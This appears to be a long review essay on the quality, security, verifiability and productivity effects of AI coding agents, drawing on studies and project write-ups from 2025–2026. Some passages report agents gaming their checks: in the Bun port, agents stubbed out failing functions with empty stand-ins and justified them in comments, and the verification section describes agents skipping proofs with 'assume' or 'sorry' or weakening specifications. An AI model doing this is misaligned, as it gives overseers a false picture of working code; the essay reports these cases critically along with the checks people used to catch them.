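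Two studies of accepted work in real projects reach different conclusions. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for eight types of suspicious pattern, including database queries built by joining strings. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times the usual size. Agents were less likely than humans to write passwords directly into the code.

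Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studied 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 with a broader analyser. Per line of code changed, agents introduced 1.51 times as many high-severity security warnings as people did. This comparison is the fairer of the two because it accounts for the amount of code and for differences between projects. Even so, agents and people may have received different kinds of work, and some of the "human" code probably came from AI tools that left no trace.

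### Rework after a change is accepted

If AI code contained many more hidden faults, projects should have to repair it more often. Xia and Miller followed individual lines of code to see whether a later commit changed them and why. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used a language model to find later pull requests that fixed an accepted one, and checked its judgements against human ones. Kraishan counted reverts, in which a project undoes a change. *Will It Survive?* (2026) measures how long lines last before anyone modifies them.

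| Study | What it measured | Agent code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Any later change to a line | 11% higher rate, not statistically significant |
| Xia and Miller | A later correction to a line | 49% higher rate |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A fix within 30 days | 1.62 times the odds |
| Kraishan | A revert within 90 days | Codex 6.1%, Devin 14.5%, humans 11.5% |
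| *Will It Survive?* | Any later change, counting each pull request equally | 17% lower rate |

Agents' code was repaired more often than human code, but both rates were low. In Xia and Miller's data, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines after 180 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found fixes for 3.68% of the agents' pull requests and 2.34% of human ones in the shared period. In their full set of agent work, the agent that wrote the original code also wrote 69.6% of the fixes.

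Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compare agents with humans in the same projects over the same months, which makes the baseline for their odds ratio fair in one important respect. Kraishan's revert figures are less well matched. The human pull requests come from 810 projects that also contain 9,750 agent pull requests, but the revert rate for Codex alone is based on 17,756 pull requests. At least 8,000 of those must come from other projects, where developers may revert changes more or less often.

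Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, investigated why such studies disagree. They ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same data, changing how they counted and grouped the code. Some of these choices can greatly affect the result, such as whether to count changes or lines. If an agent writes nine changes of ten lines each, which all survive, and one change of 910 lines, which the project soon replaces, then 10% of its changes failed but 91% of its lines did.

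If one commit rewrites a thousand lines, counting them as a thousand independent events makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed code from the agent Devin changing sooner than human code. Only three did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Code from agents under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly all versions of the analysis.

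Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. They too found no significant overall difference, but whether agent code needed more corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit. The higher repair rate is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' similar finding, reached by another method, makes the higher rate more plausible.

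Differences between projects may matter more than the average. In Xia and Miller's data, the rate of changes to agent code relative to human code was roughly 6% higher for each ten-point increase in the share of pull requests a project merged without review. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways too, so this does not prove that more review would reduce those changes.

### Duplication and later changes

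Code that works correctly can still be hard to maintain. Duplication is a common complaint, and half of Tufano and colleagues' interviewees mentioned it. If an agent writes a second function for sorting customers when one already exists, someone may later correct where "de Souza" appears in one function's results and leave the other wrong.

Whether agents or people produce more duplicate code may depend on how duplication is measured. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) counts pieces of code that do the same job, even if they are worded differently, and reports that agents write more redundant code than people. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) counts repeated lines and reports more duplication in human-written files, where 27.57% of lines were duplicates. Both results could be true if people tend to copy existing code and agents tend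 to write new code that does the same job.

Agents seem to rewrite existing code even when they can see it. In experiments in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), showing agents the complete source of earlier work barely increased reuse. Human reviewers may not correct this, since *More Code, Less Reuse* finds that they responded less negatively to AI pull requests than to human ones, even though the AI code was more redundant.

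*Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, provides the best comparison of the maintainability of code written with and without AI. Some developers worked on a Java program with AI assistants and others without, and different developers then modified the results by hand. The trial found no reliable difference in how efficiently the second group could modify the two kinds of code. The first developer's skill affected the quality of the final code more than AI use did. Random assignment removes the worry that developers using AI were given easier or harder work. But the trial tested the assistants of 2025 with a human developer in charge, so it provides little evidence about agents that write most of a project.

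### Whether people understand their own code

A programmer who writes a function by hand has to decide how it works, and remembers some of those decisions later. Someone who accepts generated code can skip making them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested the effect with 54 computer science students, who built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

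The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then scored much lower on questions about what their code contained and what its parts were for. There was no clear gap on questions about how the page would behave if someone changed the code. In a second task, all students extended their own programs using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, the former agent users did worse. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the tool had affected the quality of the first programs.

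*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short program themselves and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both. Participants checked the program they had written themselves in 20% less time and found 11% more of its errors. Comprehension was significantly lower among those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task.

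Both studies make fair comparisons but cover only small programs and a single session. A professional who works on a system for years may gradually learn the generated code, or may understand a shrinking share of it as an agent adds more. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described giving bugs back to an AI because people could not understand the code, then running the existing tests to check the repair. This can work for a long time, but the team then depends on the tests to detect faults.

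### Outages and surveys

Companies care most about outages, but public evidence on them is weak. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). According to *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), 81% of the leaders reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also said their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.

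The 81% figure would be unsurprising even if AI code were no worse than human code. Suppose AI contributes to half of a company's changes, all changes are equally likely to cause trouble, and the company has five incidents in six months. The chance that at least one involves AI is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Comparing AI code with human code would require the number of incidents per change for each. The debugging hours are managers' estimates, and there is no figure from before the companies adopted AI to compare them with.

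Undo benefits if companies worry about debugging, which is a reason to treat its survey answers with caution but doesn't make them false. The same caution applies to reports from other vendors, including Veracode, which sells security testing. Internal documents can be more informative than surveys. Tufano and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that internal Amazon material linked a series of serious outages partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon's engineers could examine the actual failures, though the report gives no comparable rate for human changes.

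### AI reviewers

Language models can also look for faults in code written by people or other models. Many of Tufano and colleagues' interviewees asked a second model to review the first one's work. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that AI tools have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in human-written code that experts and automated tests had already examined heavily, and predicts that they will do the same in generated code.

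The security benchmark offers indirect support for using a different model as reviewer. The best single model wrote a working and secure program for 25.1% of Wu and colleagues' tasks, but at least one of the six models did so for 44.0%, so models differ in which security flaws they avoid. Wu and colleagues did not test the models as reviewers, however. A reviewer would have to recognise the flaw in another model's program, which may be easier than avoiding it while writing, and would also have to leave sound code alone.

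Overcautious repairs are a problem. In one of Al Mamun and Uddin's tasks, a program had to store a user's language preferences. When a model was given catalogue entries on weaknesses relevant to the task, its code blocked the attack but accepted only one language at a time, so it rejected ordinary lists of several languages. SecGent guards against this by keeping a repair only if it improves either the functional or the security test results without worsening the other. Most of the benefit from its repairs came from restoring lost functions.

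Letting an agent check its own work is less dependable. *DualGauge* (2025), which also scores function and security together, describes agents that wrote their own tests and submitted their code as soon as it passed. It concludes that this process does not reliably make code both correct and secure. An agent that writes the customer search without handling hostile input may also leave hostile input out of its tests. A second model might include it, but someone would still have to specify which staff may see home addresses.

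## Large projects that succeed because the result is easy to check

During 2026, coding agents completed several programs that would have taken people months or years to write. Two were far larger than any program in SpecBench, where the gap between visible and held-out scores grew with program size. Their advantage over most software was that a machine could check the work easily and in great detail while the agents were still doing it.

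### Correcting mistakes along the way

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that easy checking helps both when a model is trained and when it is used. Developers can train the model on tasks that a program can score, and the model can then check its own work on the job. It writes tests, runs the program, fixes what fails and repeats the process for as long as someone pays for the computing time.

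Developers can score some tasks during training even though the agent cannot work out the score itself. Greenblatt's impression is that agents do much worse on these tasks than on ones they can check themselves, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, most of the benefit of easy checking comes from agents correcting their work during the task rather than from training.

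Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, the agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of them, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Without checks, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An agent that makes half as many mistakes still succeeds less than 1% of the time. But if tests expose 90% of the first agent's mistakes and it repairs all of those, its chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the tests expose 99%, the chance rises to 90%. This assumes that repairs cause no new mistakes, which is often false in large programs.

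On 1 March 2026, Greenblatt estimated time horizons for tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, assuming publicly available models, a good scaffold and a budget similar to the cost of human labour. He put the 50% horizon between a month and several years, and thought the 90% horizon was much shorter. For the end of 2026, he forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days. He thought the 50% horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks, whereas he had previously expected it to be about four times as long.

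In METR's formula with β = 1, the 90% horizon is one-ninth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) has a 90% horizon of about 220 hours. With the same 50% horizon and a β of about 0.4, the 90% horizon would be only eight hours, but the model would succeed on 73% of month-long tasks. On such a flat curve, task length is a poor predictor of whether the model will succeed. Greenblatt thinks that most failures occur because some tasks are harder for the model than others, and that random slips matter less. Completing one year-long project is therefore weak evidence that the model will complete the next.

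These are one person's judgements, based on other people's demonstrations, some unpublished at the time, and on his own experiments. The experiments included two software projects that would each take people roughly 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and left the agents mostly alone, and they completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program rivalled a closed-source product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. He did not name either program, so outsiders cannot check his assessment.

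The code quality was low, although Greenblatt later found ways to improve it. The agents often made poor choices about what to work on next and tended to treat the work as finished before attempting the harder improvements. He had to remind them of their priorities, tell them to continue and ask them to clean up their code, which his instructions already required. These problems did not make the projects fail, because the agents could keep iterating. He expects this approach to work less well for programs that can't be built piece by piece, such as those that run many processes at once or depend on difficult algorithms.

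### A C compiler checked against GCC

Greenblatt found agents especially good at replacing an existing program. The old program's output shows what the new one should do in many cases that a written request doesn't specify. Anyone replacing the customer-sorting program can run the old one on any list to get the expected output, including where "de Souza" belongs.

A compiler is a good candidate because it can be checked against existing compilers for the same language. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. SpecBench later tested this compiler. The agents had no internet access. Each ran in an endless loop, claiming a task by writing a small text file, doing the work and merging it with the others' changes.

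At first the agents worked through existing compiler test suites. With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source project, such as the database SQLite. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

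Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, solved this with GCC, the existing C compiler. A new testing script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and the script could switch some of these to GCC and try again. If it switches half of the suspect files each time, it can trace a single fault among 1,000 files in about ten rounds. With this method, different agents could work on different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with Claude's compiler, and finding these took a further search for pairs. The method requires a second working compiler but no expected output for individual files.

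Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and put most of his effort into their tests and working environment. He wrote that the checker had to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. He watched for recurring mistakes and designed tests to catch them. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added an automatic check on every change. He had the tests print only a few lines, since long output crowds out information the model needs. He also added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours on testing.

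The finished compiler can build Linux for three processor families, and it can compile and run the game Doom. It fails on some other projects, so it is not a drop-in replacement for GCC. Its programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. One piece of start-up code for ordinary PCs has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the new compiler's version took more than 60, so it calls GCC for that piece. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but fixes often broke something else.

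His experience with the previous model shows how much the choice of check matters. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the Opus 4.6 compiler's code. According to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and believes that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates coding.

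### Moving a program to another language

Programmers have long warned against rewriting software that works. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called it "the single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make, as *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) notes. The newsletter lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that have recently rewritten large programs or begun to.

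Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, is the best-documented case. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust can prevent many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 agents at a time, running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, ported 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and says they would never have spent a year on the port.

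The port had two strong checks from the start, Bun's test suite and the old Zig code. The test suite was in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could run unchanged on the new version. On one operating system it contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual comparisons. One agent translated each Zig file, and two others checked the translation against the original for differences in behaviour.

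Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When he noticed a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Before merging the port, he confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not deleted or skipped any. He also read much of the new code alongside the old.

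This supervision mattered when the new code had about 16,000 compiler errors and the agents' task was to make every part compile. Some agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. The full test suite would probably have exposed many of the empty functions later, but by then the agents would have built more code on top of them.

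A large test suite can also reject an improvement. One test fed Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required it to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the whole file correctly and failed the test.

The port passed the entire test suite but still had bugs. Sumner counted 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the port and no longer did, and his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In Zig, an "assert" statement checks a condition and always runs the code inside it. The similar Rust statement and any code inside it are left out of the version that users receive. One such statement contained a step that updated web pages during development, so the feature worked in the programmers' test version but sometimes broke for users.

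Another regression occurred because an agent left a temporary number in the code. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. There was also an old indexing mistake near the limit, which the agents had copied faithfully from the Zig version. A faithful translation preserves old mistakes unless a test exposes them.

After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds many generated inputs to the code to find crashes. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 reproducible bugs in the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6.

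Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he was describing his employer's product. But Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, and Simon Willison (2026) found that version's number in his own copy of Claude Code.

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved the software behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite this size was not affordable before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines in 128 pull requests. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes, and GitHub released new versions throughout. An interface between the two languages let old and new parts run together. When a gradual port breaks something, the latest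 change is the most likely cause. Sumner had decided against this method for Bun because someone has to remove the connecting code later.

Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited GitHub's port to one engineer and $120,000 in model usage. According to Engineer's Codex, one engineer drove most of the work with a team's support, and put the bill at about that sum. The pull requests must have averaged more than 6,000 lines. Reading them all once at 400 lines an hour would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a working year, so the reviewers probably relied on the tests for much of the checking.

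All three accounts come from companies that sell coding agents, and companies seldom publicise projects they abandon. So the accounts show that such projects can succeed, but not how often they do.

### How a machine checks every input

When Rust's compiler accepts ordinary code, it has established that certain memory errors cannot occur on any input, which no test suite can do. This guarantee does not cover code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which made up about 4% of the new Bun. Every program should avoid these errors, so Rust's designers could write the rules once for everybody, but a rule about what a particular program should do has to come from someone who knows its purpose.

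Formal verification extends this kind of check to such rules. Dafny, a programming language built for the purpose, lets a programmer state what code may assume about its input and what it guarantees about its result. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds the whole numbers from 0 to n and guarantees that the result equals n(n + 1)/2 for every non-negative n.

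The program starts with i = 0 and s = 0. It then repeatedly raises i by one and adds the new i to s, until i reaches n. To prove the guarantee, the programmer or agent supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here it is s = i(i + 1)/2. The checker then has to confirm three things:

- The invariant is true at the start, since 0 = 0 × 1/2.
- If it is true before a step, it is true afterwards. The new total is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, the same formula with i + 1 in place of i.
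- When the loop stops, i = n, so the invariant gives s = n(n + 1)/2.

Dafny also checks that the loop stops, which it must because i gets closer to n each time. Dafny does this without running the program, using algebra that holds for n = 5 billion as well as n = 5, whereas testing the program with n = 5 would check only that case.

Dafny passes such steps to an automatic solver. In Lean, the agent writes a more detailed proof and the system checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Both reject faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the prover. If "wrong" means violating the specification, the share of wrong programs that get through (f in the earlier formula for training) falls to zero.

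However, the agent must not be able to skip the proof or change what has to be proved. Dafny's "assume" command makes the checker accept a claim without proof, and Lean's "sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof. An agent could also weaken the guarantee until it is trivial. Breen and colleagues therefore reject any file that uses such commands or drops part of the original specification, and they use a second model to look for subtler tricks.

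### Results on verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "vericoding" for generating code with a proof that it meets a formal specification, in contrast to vibe coding. They collected 12,504 specifications, kept most of them after quality checks, and usually gave each of nine models five attempts per task. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a system for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. The models could usually write a plausible program easily but had difficulty proving it correct. Adding a description in ordinary English did not improve the results.

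OpenAI's o3 showed the same imbalance in 2025 on VERINA, a Lean benchmark. It wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but completed the proofs for only 4.9%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

Agents that could revise their work did much better in 2026. Breen and colleagues' system, AxDafny, returns the checker's error messages to the model for up to 20 attempts. On 250 contest problems with formal specifications, it produced verified solutions for 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. AxDafny solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

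In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found an even larger improvement on CLEVER, a set of 161 small Lean tasks in which the model also writes the specification. In the original evaluation, models had completed one task. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced a defensible specification and a program proved to meet it for 151 of the 157 solvable tasks (96.2%). Under the benchmark's stricter rule, which requires proof that the model's specification is equivalent to the official one, it completed 59.

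Bursuc and colleagues say that most of their tasks take fewer than 100 lines to solve, so the results do not show that an agent could verify a program the size of Bun.

### A proof of the wrong statement

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read carefully. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean needs only to confirm that the Lean version of the statement, and the definitions behind it, match the conjecture. The hypothesis is that every solution of ζ(s) = 0, apart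 from the negative even integers, has real part ½. Mathematicians had already defined the function ζ, and they have agreed on this statement for over 160 years.

A new program has no such agreed statement. Somebody has to write the specification, and can get it wrong. Suppose a company wants a verified program that sorts a list of numbers, and its specification requires only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers out of order. The proof is easy and completely valid. The company could add conditions one at a time, but a wrong program can satisfy several of them together:

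| The specification now also requires | A wrong program that satisfies everything so far | Its output for 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output in ascending order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| Output as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every output number occurs in the input | Repeat the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| Every input number occurs in the output | List each number once in order, then repeat the largest to fill the list | 1, 3, 3 |
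| Each number occurs as often as in the input | None; the output must be correct | 1, 1, 3 |

The fourth specification is the most dangerous because it looks complete and guarantees the right answer whenever the numbers are all different. A faulty program can be proved to meet it, even though a single test with a repeated number could expose the fault.

Even the last specification doesn't limit how long the program can take. A program could try every possible order of the list until it finds the sorted one, and a proof checker would accept it. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take 77 years to try at a billion a second. AxDafny also produced verified solutions that were too slow. Breen and colleagues translated its 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran the contests' original tests. Only 38 passed. None of the others gave a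 wrong answer, but 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. Part of the slowness came from the translation, and the rest came from specifications that didn't cover speed, which let the agent choose slow methods that were easier to verify.

Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of CLEVER's 161 official specifications to be faulty, and the benchmark's developers accepted all of these findings. A common error was to write "and" instead of "if … then". For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the specification should require that if the list has any numbers, the result is the largest of them. With "and", it requires both that the list has numbers and that the result is the largest. No program can meet the first requirement when the list is empty, so the specification rejects every program. Other specifications were too weak, and agents often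 proved programs correct against a faulty specification without noticing the fault. Attempting the proofs exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. Comparing each official specification with one that an agent had written independently exposed most of the rest.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their successful results by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a verification rate alone can mean little. They reproduced an earlier method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. On one benchmark, the checker accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs made no formal guarantee about their output. The method's own examples did not require any. For those programs, the checker confirmed little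 more than that the code was well formed and would finish.

Their own system requires every program to satisfy a separately written specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. If the tests and the translation into Rust are sound, the specifications for those programs missed part of the task. These failure rates are much lower than one would expect from worthless specifications, but too high to treat "verified" as "correct".

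Researchers have begun to score specifications as well as proofs. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) presents a 400-problem benchmark that measures whether a model's specification covers the request and whether its code meets that specification. VeriContest, one of the benchmarks that Vempaty and colleagues used, turns a specification into a small program and tests it on right and wrong answers. For the input 3, 1, 1, a sorting specification should accept 1, 1, 3 and reject 1, 3, 3. This method would catch the fourth specification in the table, provided that the wrong answers included some with repeated numbers.

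## What happens to developers' productivity

The agents that ported Bun worked from a finished program and a large test suite, so there was little left to decide about what the new version should do. On most projects, developers spend much of their time making such decisions, reviewing changes, debugging and talking to each other. An agent that writes code in minutes does not remove this work, and can add to it.

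### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation does only so much for the whole. The rule now named after him applies to other kinds of work too. If a step takes a share p of the total time, and a tool makes that step s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose writing code takes up 30 days of a 100-day project. Making it five times as fast cuts the 30 days to 6, so the project takes 76 days and the speedup is 1.32. If the code appeared instantly, the project would still take 70 days, a speedup of 1.43. Brooks's formula for eliminating accidental work is the same rule with an infinite s.

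Writing and testing code plausibly make up 30% of software development. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an estimate of 25–35% by the consultancy Bain. It also cites monitoring data in which the median developer coded for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. At that share, even producing code instantly would make developers only 1.12 times as fast overall.

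The formula holds only if the rest of the work stays the same, but AI changes that work too. Suppose AI also makes the other 70 days of work 1.5 times as fast, by running tests and explaining unfamiliar code. The project then takes about 53 days, and the speedup is 1.9. AI can also make the other work take longer. If 20 of the 70 days are code review, and the extra code stretches review to 30 days, the project takes 86 days and the speedup falls to 1.16. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, review and security do, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

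AI also changes which tasks people attempt. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who codes with an agent for four hours, four times as fast as by hand, and then spends four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work and meetings would have taken 20 hours, so the speedup is 2.5. But if the researcher also spent half of each eight-hour day coding before AI, that old day's work now takes five hours, a speedup of 1.6. The two figures differ because the researcher now does more coding, and the value of the extra coding depends on whether anybody needed it. When one METR employee looked back at eight pull requests, about three and a half were work that the employee would not have done without AI.

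### METR's two trials

The best-known experiment on AI and programming is now mainly of historical interest. METR ran it between February and June 2025, and *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects on which they had worked for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had defined each task before the flip, so using AI to write longer code or split the work into more pull requests could not improve the result.

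Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

Several features of the trial made it hard for AI to help. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models.

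METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they do not trust its results. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the trial does not by itself establish that AI saved any time.

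METR (2026) nevertheless thinks the true gain is likely larger, mainly because the trial missed the people and tasks that stood to gain most. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

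This kind of selection can hide most of a gain. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and three that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 130 hours to 69, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

METR's data had other problems. Some developers did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their reported times unreliable. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have kept some developers from taking part. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

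### How fast people think they are

Experiments that forbid AI are becoming hard to run, so METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI let them do tasks three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though the project hardly needs one.

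Both figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know how badly the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong feelings about AI.

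METR also had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven employees' Claude Code sessions from January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the hours the employees had spent. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity, because the transcripts leave out everything people did without AI, and the model usually estimated longer times than people did. The employee with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed much of the benefit of running agents in parallel.

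### More code, fewer extra releases

Company records cover far more people than trials do, over months of ordinary work. But developers in these records don't receive AI at random, so researchers have to estimate what those who used it would have done without AI.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They used the records of colleagues who never tried either tool to predict how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without them. The engineers merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade over four months. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a false starting date three months earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should. The engineers had used older AI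 tools for years, so the 24% is a gain on top of any from those tools. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their questions and interpretation.

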